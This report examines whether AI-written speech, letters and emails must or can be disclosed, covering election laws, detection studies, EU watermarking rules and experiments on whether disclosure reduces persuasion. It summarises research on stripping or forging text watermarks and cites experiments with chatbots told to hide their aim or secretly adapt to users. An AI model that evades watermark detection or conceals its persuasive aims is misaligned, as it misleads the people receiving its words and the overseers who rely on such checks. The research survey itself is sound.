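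No general US election law requires a candidate to disclose an AI-written speech. The laws that many states have passed since 2019 mostly target "synthetic media", usually realistic images, audio or video. Maine's LD 517 is typical. It requires a campaign to state that a communication contains manipulated or altered "audio, video and/or images", according to Recording Law's *Maine AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The legal tracker Ungovr lists the law as enacted in March 2026. A leaflet written entirely by AI would not need the statement unless it also contained an altered picture.

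Florida's 2024 law is worded more broadly, covering political ads that contain "other digital content" made with generative AI, which might include text. But the ad must also appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and its maker must intend to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. A video of a candidate reading an AI-written speech doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because she really did give the speech.

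Wisconsin's law leaves a little more room for argument. It applies to campaign audio and video that generative AI substantially produced in whole or in part. If a candidate reads an AI-written script to the camera in an ad, one could argue that AI produced part of the content, since the words are most of what viewers get from it. The better reading is that "audio or video content" refers to sounds and pictures, which AI did not produce in this case. Otherwise, the law would require a label on a video of a real person speaking sincerely but not on an AI-written email making the same promises.

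The large advertising platforms made a similar distinction. Google's rule for election ads, from November 2023, and Meta's for political ads, from January 2024, require advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic or altered images, video and audio, but not who wrote the text or script.

A canvasser who knocks on doors and recites AI-written lines from a phone falls even further outside these laws, because she uses no ad and no synthetic media. If the campaign replaced her with a phone call in a synthetic voice, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on artificial voices would apply. A legislature could extend election law to her script, but a duty to disclose who wrote political speech would face serious constitutional objections.

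### Letters and comments in other people's names

A legislator who receives 500 letters about a bill treats them as evidence that 500 people care about it. AI makes such letters easy to write, but whether they mislead depends mostly on the people whose names are on them.

Some people knowingly send AI-written letters. In November 2025 *The Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and draft an objection. The residents who pay for it have decided to object, and they submit the letter themselves. The letters therefore don't mislead planning officials about who opposes the building, though officials may resent the extra work.

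In other cases, the people named did not agree. The Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator found such cases when it contacted some supposed senders of comments on its gas-appliance plan. It contacted too few to show how many other comments were unauthorised, and some senders may well have agreed to take part.

Impersonation on this scale predates generative AI. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found nearly 18 million fakes among the more than 22 million comments that the FCC received in 2017 about repealing its net-neutrality rules. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fakes. The firms it hired to find supporters of the repeal mostly invented people's consent and used their real names. A college student submitted another 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal, under software-generated names.

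Those campaigns relied heavily on repeated wording, which helped investigators spot them. An early experiment suggested that AI could remove this clue. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators in 2020. The emails covered six policy issues and took both left-wing and right-wing positions. People wrote some of them, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest from human-written examples. The researchers randomly assigned which emails each legislator received and counted the replies.

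Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. The gap was small but statistically significant overall, though not on three of the six issues. GPT-3, which wrote the AI emails, is now a very old model, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Current models would probably do at least as well.

A reply is also weak evidence of influence, since an office may answer an email politely and ignore it. Legislators' offices responded to AI-written emails almost as often as to human-written ones, but both types came from researchers, not real constituents, so the experiment did not test whether offices could tell a willing sender from an invented one. Some legislators told the researchers that their districts were so small that they could spot a fake from the name. That check would fail if a campaign used real constituents' names without asking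 them.

### Which of these rules fit case C?

The rules in this section depend on whether AI wrote the words, whether a suitable person checked them, and whether the person named as the sender agreed.

| Rule | Does AI authorship matter? | Does human checking matter? | Does the named sender's agreement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (patients) | Yes, it creates the duty to disclose | Yes, a licensed provider's review removes the duty | No |
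| Illinois therapy act | Yes, AI may not supply therapeutic communication | Yes, for recommendations and treatment plans | No |
| Miami-Dade and Cherokee County orders | Yes, lawyers must disclose it | Lawyers must check their filings anyway | No |
| Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules | Only because it triggers the duty to check | Yes, this is the main requirement | No |
| Typical election laws on synthetic media | Not for text or scripts | No | No |
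| California SB 1159 (government agencies) | Not when people use AI for their own participation | No | Yes |

Case C, in which supporters sign AI-written letters to a legislator, falls outside almost all of these disclosure rules. The supporters are not treating patients or filing briefs, and their letters contain no synthetic media. They need not disclose the AI drafting, even if they sign without reading. SB 1159's ban on faking a person's participation comes closest to applying, but it may not cover letters to an individual legislator. Elsewhere, the group might still face claims for fraud or impersonation.

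Extending the health or court rules to these letters would not help the legislator much. Under a version of AB 3030, the group could avoid a label by having an expert review the template, but the expert's approval would not show what the constituent thinks. A court-style certificate would make each supporter vouch for the letter's facts and analysis, which lawyers are trained and paid to do but people writing to their representatives have never had to do.

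The sender's agreement is much closer to what the legislator wants to know. The group could show each supporter the full letter before asking for a signature, and keep a record of who signed. A record alone is not enough, because in the net-neutrality case the broadband campaign hired firms that invented theirs. A legislator's staff can also contact some of the senders, as the air-quality regulator did. Asking them what they think of the bill would help identify those who signed without reading.

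## Can listeners or software detect AI-written speech?

Listeners usually cannot tell that AI wrote what a person is saying to them. Software does better with long text, especially if the AI company put a watermark in it, but a phone call gives it little text to analyze. During the call in case A, the customer has no reliable way to find out whether AI is writing the worker's lines. She can only ask him, and he may not answer honestly.

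### The echoborg experiments

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments with echoborgs, people who repeat a chatbot's words face to face. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, compared talking to an echoborg with reading replies from the same kind of chatbot on a screen. A researcher in another room read the chatbot's replies into a microphone, and a trained speaker heard them through an earpiece and repeated them. Each conversation lasted ten minutes.

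The first experiment was a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Each of 41 judges typed messages to two partners, one human and one a chatbot called Cleverbot. For 21 judges, the replies appeared on a screen. The other 20 heard the replies from two people sitting opposite them, and knew that both were repeating someone else's words. All 21 judges who read the replies correctly identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them, so having a person speak its replies did little to help the chatbot pass. But the judges who heard Cleverbot's replies rated its human-likeness at 4.1 out of 10, compared with 2.1 from those who read them.

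In the second experiment, 58 participants learned that their partner was either delivering a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot, Cleverbot. Of the 30 who read the replies, 11 thought a person was pretending. Of the 28 who heard them from a person, 22 thought so.

The third experiment is closest to case A, because its 41 participants thought they were meeting another participant for a chat and had no reason to expect a machine. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies on a screen mentioned that it seemed they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with only 3 of the 20 who had met an echoborg.

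However, 15 of those 20 suspected that their partner was acting or giving scripted answers. They had noticed something wrong with the words but attributed it to the person rather than to a machine. The 20 also felt less comfortable than the participants who read the replies. Corti and Gillespie cautioned that the laboratory setting may have made people more suspicious than they would be elsewhere.

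The chatbots were also very weak by current standards. Cleverbot assembled its replies from old conversations with internet users, and chatbots of that period lost track of the topic. In the trials that Corti and Gillespie timed, replies took four to six seconds on average. A modern language model gives relevant answers, and the sales tool that Qiu and colleagues tested was faster, so most of what made the echoborgs seem odd would disappear.

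A modern chatbot can pass for human even without a person to speak its words. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text chats when the model was instructed to adopt a particular persona. Nobody appears to have repeated the third echoborg experiment with a model like that, but it would be surprising if more people detected the AI than in the original.

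People are poor at noticing when a speaker is delivering someone else's words, even when another person supplies them. In the 1970s and 1980s, Milgram secretly supplied the answers that 11- and 12-year-old children gave in interviews with teachers, and none of the teachers noticed. As chatbots improve, listeners have even fewer reasons to be suspicious.

The worker in case A reads from a screen, and many people sound flat when they read aloud. An echoborg instead hears the words and repeats them, a technique called speech shadowing. According to Gillespie and Corti, a practised shadower can follow about a quarter of a second behind. A tool that spoke into the worker's headset might therefore be harder to notice than one that displayed text, though he would have even less time to consider each line.

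### Can people recognise AI writing?

The client in case B and the legislator in case C have an easier task, since they can reread the message, but most people still do badly. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to identify AI-written profiles from dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants did about as well as chance. They tended to treat contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a language model can easily produce all of these.

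Experience with AI writing tools can make people much better at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, tested readers on 300 articles. When five frequent users of these tools voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one. People who rarely used the tools did little better than chance.

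This helps a legislator whose staff use chatbots every day, but it helps a customer on the phone less. The expert readers had whole articles and could look for patterns in structure and tone. The customer hears two or three sentences at a time while deciding whether she needs flood cover.

Typical AI vocabulary is also becoming a less reliable clue that a speech was written by AI. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that people used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often in recorded talks after its release. A speaker who says "delve" may be reading an AI script, or may have picked up the word from a chatbot or a colleague.

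### AI-text detectors and false positives

Several companies sell software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Most of these detectors are AI models that have learned statistical differences between human and AI writing, so they don't require the AI company to mark its text. They can miss AI text (a false negative) or flag human writing as AI (a false positive).

Early detectors often missed AI-written text and often flagged human writing as AI-written. OpenAI's own tool, which it withdrew in July 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays.

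The best current detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI-written counterparts. One commercial detector, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero on medium and long passages. The open-source detector did far worse, so a person accused of using AI should ask which detector the accuser used.

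Even a low false-positive rate matters when most writers are human. Suppose a legislator receives 1,000 letters and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 90 AI letters and 9 human ones, so about one flag in eleven would be false. A detector with the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 tool would flag 26 AI letters and 81 human ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false.

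Detectors are less suited to phone calls. They learn mainly from written text, whereas a call transcript consists of short turns with interruptions, repetitions and transcription errors. A call-centre script written by a human marketing team may also resemble AI text, because both tend to be polite, fluent and generic. A low error rate on news articles is therefore weak evidence that the error rate would be low in case A.

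### What Article 50(2) requires

Marking AI text when the system produces it avoids some of this guesswork. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text and make them detectable as artificial. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treats marking and detectability as separate requirements, so a provider that marks its text but offers no way to check for the mark has not complied.

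The duty covers content that mixes human and AI work, but it has three exceptions. The first covers AI used under legal authority to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The second covers AI that helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. The third covers AI that does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. The Commission counts translations as exempt, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

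In case B, the provider therefore has no duty to mark the email if the salesperson writes an apology herself and the AI system only corrects her spelling. The provider must mark the reply if she types "reply to this" and the system writes all of it. This matches the distinction between edited and AI-scripted text fairly well, although the provider must add the mark and the salesperson may not know it is there.

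Neither of two exemptions in the guidelines would free the company behind an agent-assist tool from the duty in case A. The first covers some business systems, but only if their output is strictly technical and stays within the organisation. Sales lines are meant for customers, so they fail both conditions. The second covers real-time content that people consume immediately, if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed know that AI produced it. This exemption does not apply to content that someone records or passes on, and the worker passes on every line, so the company could not rely on the argument that its lines appear on the worker's screen for only a few seconds.

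Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period to comply, which ended on 2 December 2026, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

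Article 50 requires providers to tell people, by their "first exposure" to the content, that AI made it. For marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when somebody opens a detection tool to verify the content. A client could therefore read a marked email, reply to it and sign a contract without a "first exposure" in this sense.

A hidden mark cannot replace the other disclosures in Article 50, because readers may never check for it. Under the guidelines, it is not an acceptable way to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg similarly warns businesses, in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, that a watermark does not fulfil their own duty to label what they publish.

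### The Code of Practice

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking rules. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Commission has since confirmed that the Code is adequate.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally requires two layers of marking, because no single technique is good enough on its own. The first is metadata with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. The second is a watermark, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata is.

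Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document needs both metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, needs only a watermark because it has nowhere to carry metadata. If the salesperson asks an AI system for a PDF brochure, the file should arrive with both marks, but a chatbot reply she copies into an email carries only the watermark.

The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model works with. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said this is roughly 150 words. The drafters chose the threshold because current techniques could not mark shorter text with even basic reliability.

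This exemption would cover nearly all the answers in case A, because those from Qiu and colleagues' sales tool would nearly always be under 150 words. The worker could read out 40 of them in an afternoon, thousands of words in total, without one long enough for the Code to require a watermark. A provider may watermark them anyway, for example because its underlying model watermarks everything, but the customer cannot count on it.

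Signatories must provide detection tools, normally free of charge, but they may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts because its results can be unreliable. The Code's list of experts includes regulators, police, journalists, researchers and civil-society organisations. The client in case B is unlikely to qualify. Legislators' staff are not on the list, though it is not exhaustive.

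Each company's watermark may also need its own detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make the detectors work together, for example through a shared tool or a public signal that shows which detector to use. Until then, a legislator's assistant who finds no mark with one company's tool may have to try all the others.

Two further techniques are optional. Fingerprinting stores a condensed description of the output, and logging stores the output itself, so that someone can later search for a match. The Code suggests that logging may suit text. It could work even for a reply of ten distinctive words, which is too short for a watermark, but the provider would have to keep the logs, and the Code requires limits on how long it does so. (The calling firm's own records are another possible source of proof, which matters for enforcement.)

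Signatories may also offer detectors that work without marks, as commercial detectors do. In June 2026, the drafters did not consider these mature enough to meet the Act's standards. That judgement is harsher than Jabarian and Imas's results for the best product would suggest, but a provider has to detect its own output across many languages and uses, not only in English passages of reasonable length.

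### Marking rules in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but its disclosure and detection duties don't cover the text itself. The act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-made images, audio and video, offer a free detection tool for those formats, and let users add a visible label. A 2025 amendment postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 began to apply.

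Like US robocall and election law, the act would therefore cover a synthetic copy of the worker's voice but not the script he reads in his own voice.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible labels to several kinds of AI output, including text from chatbots and writing tools. The label can appear in the text or beside it on the screen. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and the rules encourage them to use watermarks. People who publish AI-generated content through online services must declare it.

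In this respect, China goes further than the EU towards authorship disclosure. A salesperson who posts an AI-written product review online should declare that AI wrote it, even if a colleague has checked it. But the user's duty applies to content published through online services, so it does not appear to cover a phone call or a private email. In case A, the label would be on the worker's screen, where only he can see it. Providers may also supply text without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and if the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

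### How a watermark in text works

The best-known watermark design, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), relies on the fact that a language model often has several good choices for the next token.

Suppose the model has written "Your policy covers" and the next word could be "damage", "losses" or "repairs". The watermarking system combines the previous token, "covers", with a secret key to produce a number. It uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary, apparently at random, into a favoured group and the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens before the next one is selected. If "losses" is favoured this time, it becomes more likely to appear.

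The system repeats this for every token, and the division changes each time because it depends on the previous token. The reader sees a normal sentence, but someone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each position and count how many the text contains. Watermarked text contains more of them than ordinary text, which has roughly the share that chance predicts.

The bonus that a watermark gives favoured tokens has little effect where only one token makes sense. If an insurance policy costs £412, the model should write "412" whether or not that token is favoured. Prices, names and legal disclaimers are therefore hard to watermark, and sales calls contain a lot of them.

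Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks text by a different method, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024). It draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them. Secret scores that depend on the preceding text decide each round, and the final winner becomes the next token. In a test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, the researchers found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and ordinary responses.

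### A worked example

For the favoured-token design, a detector can measure the evidence with this formula:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of favoured tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens, and g is the share that would be favoured by chance. The top of the fraction is how many more favoured tokens the text has than expected. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. A common threshold is a z of 4, which ordinary text would reach roughly once in 30,000 tests.

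Suppose the watermark favours a quarter of the possible tokens at each step, so g is 0.25, and is strong enough that half the tokens in the finished text are favoured ones.

| Text | Total tokens | Favoured tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passage, unchanged | 200 | 100 | 50 | 8.2 |
| One short reply | 24 | 12 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Long passage after rewording | 200 | 75 | 50 | 4.1 |

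The long passage is far above the threshold. The short reply has the same proportion of favoured tokens but falls below it, because a small sample can easily reach that proportion by chance. About one in 140 ordinary texts of 24 tokens would contain 12 or more favoured ones. A firm that monitored thousands of calls and flagged every reply with that many would accuse many innocent workers.

Rewording removes half the excess in the third row, and the passage only just passes. A little more rewording would put it below 4.

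Combining several short replies can solve the length problem. If the worker reads out 20 replies of 24 tokens each and the detector tests them together, it finds 240 favoured tokens out of 480, and z rises to about 12.6. Even if the customer's side of the conversation adds another 480 ordinary tokens, z is still about 8.9. A detector could therefore in principle identify AI-written speech from a whole call when no single answer is enough, provided that the system marked the short answers.

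### Watermarks in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is among the first companies to put a text watermark into wide use. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking from launch for models it releases in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide. Like the academic designs, Claude's watermark influences the choice between plausible tokens, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

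Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that, according to Anthropic, the watermark survives copying, pasting and light editing. It would therefore remain if a salesperson pasted a long draft into an email and changed the greeting. The watermark contains no information that identifies a user, organisation or chat, according to Uuk, so a detector could suggest that Claude was involved but not who used it.

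A positive result does not prove that Claude composed the text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that a press release written by a person could pick up the mark if Claude tidied or translated it. Search Engine Journal noted that this can happen to translations even though the EU does not require providers to mark them. If a constituent in case C writes to her legislator in Spanish and has Claude translate the letter, the translation may test positive even though every argument in it is hers.

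A negative result proves even less. CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude-generated text* reports that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing AI text with other material can weaken the signal. The text may also come from an older model that had no watermark, or from a downloadable model whose user switched the watermark off.

Public tools for checking AI marks have come later than the marks themselves. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reported in August that no detection tool was publicly available. The vendor blog Switas reported that Anthropic opened a free checker on 2 September that checked file metadata, not watermarks in text.

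Researchers disagree more about how much work it takes to remove a text watermark than about whether people can do it. Ordinary rewording may leave enough of the watermark in a long text for a detector to find. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues found that a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise watermarked passages that people had paraphrased. That is roughly 600 words, longer than most business emails but shorter than most speeches.

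Someone trying to remove the watermark can do much better. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained small paraphrasing models that evaded every watermark they were tested against. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker could also forge a watermark on text that the watermarked model never wrote. For less than $50, their attacks removed or forged watermarks more than 80% of the time on average.

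Forgery is a particular concern in case C. A group that wanted a legislator to ignore its opponents' genuine letters could add a forged mark to copies of those letters and present the copies as evidence of an AI campaign.

### What survives when a person speaks

When the worker in case A reads his lines aloud, the metadata is lost, but a recording of a long call could still contain a detectable watermark. Speech would damage the pattern, though, in ways that copying and pasting does not. Suppose he says "um" between "covers" and "losses". In the favoured-token design, the detector uses the previous token to determine which tokens were favoured, so it would test "losses" against the wrong list. SynthID-Text's published design uses the previous four tokens, so one "um" could spoil the scores of the next four. Transcription software adds errors when its punctuation differs from the script's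 or it writes "25" where the script had "twenty-five".

None of this would matter much in a long, careful reading, since a few hundred undamaged tokens could be enough to detect a watermark. The minister who reads an AI-written speech from a teleprompter is probably the best candidate for detection, because her speech is long, she rarely departs from it, and journalists, who are on the Code's list of experts, can get a transcript. But no published test appears to have measured how well a text watermark survives being read aloud.

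A worker who puts each suggestion into his own words would remove most of the pattern. He may do so to sound more natural, not to hide anything. The detector would then find nothing, even though the customer would still be hearing the AI system's answer, reasons and perhaps mistakes.

Even a perfect watermark would not help the customer during the call, because she would decide whether to buy the policy before she could check a transcript.

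## Does disclosure reduce persuasion?

Telling readers that AI wrote a message usually does little to change how much it persuades them, but telling people at the start of a phone call that the caller is a machine can eliminate most of the caller's sales. AI-scripted speech falls between these cases because a person delivers the machine's words. No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a listener learns during a live conversation that AI wrote what the speaker is saying.

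### Labels on policy messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests of authorship disclosure. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

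The randomly chosen groups differed only in the label they saw on the message. One group read that it came from an "expert AI model", another read that a "policy expert" had written it, and a third saw no author.

The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (b = −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (b = 0.11, −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, whether they intended to share it, or how confident they were in their views. Disbelief in the labels cannot explain these results, since 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it.

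One result hints at a small penalty for the AI label. When the researchers excluded the 86 people who did not believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063), just short of the usual threshold for significance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who did not believe that an expert wrote the message may also have found it unconvincing, so excluding them could make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

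Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points (p = 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no such difference. The result may matter to a firm that sells mainly to retired people, but it needs repeating because only one of the five characteristics showed an effect.

Both hints come from comparing an AI label with a human label, a comparison readers could rarely make under a disclosure law. Most proposals would leave human-written text unlabelled, so Gallegos and colleagues argue that the unlabelled group is the right baseline for policy. Compared with that group, the AI label had almost no effect, even among people who believed it. The AI authorship was new information for many of those people, since only 31% of the people who saw no label thought AI had written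 the message.

The data do not rule out a small effect. The confidence interval includes a reduction of nearly a fifth of the average shift, which could matter in a close referendum. The researchers also chose little-discussed policies on which people were open to persuasion, and they called the AI an expert. In case B, a line saying "drafted with AI" would not reassure the client that the AI was an expert, and he may already have an opinion of the salesperson whose name is on the email.

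### Lower ratings, similar decisions

Labels lower people's ratings of a message more often than they change what people do about it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that AI labels made people think content was less accurate but had limited effects on their interest in and support for the policy it described. Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, showed 617 people an AI-made video about a time-management method. A label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on whether viewers intended to use the method or share the video.

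*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to participants' bodily signals. After the researchers revealed this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not clearly change. The researchers always revealed it halfway through the session, so the ratings may have fallen because participants were tired of the chatbot.

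Some of the evidence against AI labels is less decisive than it first appears, because a reader's opinion of how persuasive an argument is can differ from its effect on her own views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies released up to October 2025, concludes that audiences are often more sceptical of AI-labelled content. In one experiment it describes, by Teigen and colleagues, people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label.

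Studies of advice and health messages have found mixed results. Noels and colleagues report that Karinshak and colleagues found people preferred vaccine messages labelled as coming from human authorities, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to AI-written messages labelled as such. Böhm and colleagues found that people thought an adviser was less competent after learning it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

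Disclosure reduces persuasion more clearly in the case of legal advice. Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on an AI system's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source of either, but labeling the source removed this advantage. People who act on legal advice take a personal risk and usually cannot check the advice, so they would have good reason to care where it came from. The same is true of a patient who hears a receptionist read out an AI-written explanation of her blood test.

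### Sales calls from machines

The largest loss of persuasion comes from an older field experiment. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth of the rate without disclosure.

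Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and bought less. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was equally competent whether or not it disclosed what it was.

INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) explains that some customers learned about the chatbot at the start, some after the conversation and some only after they had bought something. Late disclosure reduced the loss, so a law that let firms choose when to disclose would encourage them to tell customers when the information was least useful.

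A more recently published field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls from a voice chatbot to 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech increased responses, and still improved results when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine.

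The two figures measure different things, since a driver can respond without accepting an order. Drivers also had more reason to listen, because the calls could bring them paid work. A customer who gets an unexpected call about a loan may want an excuse to hang up, and learning that the caller is an automated system gives them a good one.

Both experiments tested interaction disclosure, so neither figure is a forecast for case A. The customer in case A would learn that a machine wrote the words, but she would still have a human on the line who can at least try to understand her problem. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly in the 2019 experiment, and far more people have used AI since then.

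### Leaving before the pitch

An early disclosure can end a conversation before the speaker has made any argument. In the sales-call experiment, early disclosure made calls substantially shorter. Most laboratory studies barely measure this loss of attention because they ask people to finish reading before answering questions.

The client in case B has no such obligation. If the first line of the email says that AI wrote it, he may delete it without reading the offer. If that line is at the bottom, he would see it only after reading the argument, and the results from Gallegos and colleagues suggest it would then do little. An experiment that showed everyone the whole email might therefore find that the line had no effect in either position.

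However, Luo and colleagues found that disclosure still reduced sales after they accounted for hang-ups, so it also affected customers who stayed on the line. A live call gives a sceptical listener many chances to resist, for example by answering in single words or refusing to describe what she needs, whereas a written message stays the same whatever its reader thinks of it.

### Disclosing the motive

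An AI label may also fail to reduce persuasion because people already know they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

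But 98–99% of people in every group realised they were talking to AI, with or without the label. The result is therefore good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about case A, where the customer has no reason to think AI is involved.

A third group saw the AI label, the position the chatbot would argue for, and its instructions, including one to hide its aim. Their views shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also looked harder for flaws in the arguments and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not tell which part of the disclosure caused these differences, since everyone in this group saw all of it.

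The customer in case A already knows that a salesperson wants to sell her something, so disclosing that motive would add little. But the legislator in case C may not know that an advocacy group supplied the letter. In Goffman's terms, disclosing this would tell him something about the principal, which this experiment suggests could matter more to him than learning that AI was the author.

Disclosing a motive does not always clearly reduce persuasion, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent ebook readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. A fifth of the books were sponsored, and a chatbot tried to steer people towards them. With no disclosure, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% did, and the difference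 was not statistically significant.

Even after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. A reader who wants a particular thriller may not mind that someone paid to promote it, but she would probably find a hidden attempt to change her political views more intrusive.

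### Arguments that work without an author

A message's content can also explain why its label has little effect. Gallegos and colleagues used messages built on evidence and logic, and a reader who learns that an imported drug costs half as much learns the same fact whoever wrote the sentence. Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from facts. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a language model lost more than half its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts or evidence.

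This suggests that disclosure would matter more for messages that depend on who is speaking. If the worker in case A reads out "I have this policy for my own family", the line helps sell the policy only because the customer thinks it describes his life. Once she knows that AI wrote it, the line loses most of its persuasive force, much more than an accurate explanation of the policy's excess would. Gallegos and colleagues similarly expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI comes to rely on more human-like appeals.

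Disclosure may matter less when a message is tailored to its reader. Noels and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues found that disclosing AI use did little to reduce the persuasiveness of messages matched to the reader's personality. Apparently, a message can feel relevant to readers even if it doesn't seem to come from someone like them.

### Warnings about AI as a source

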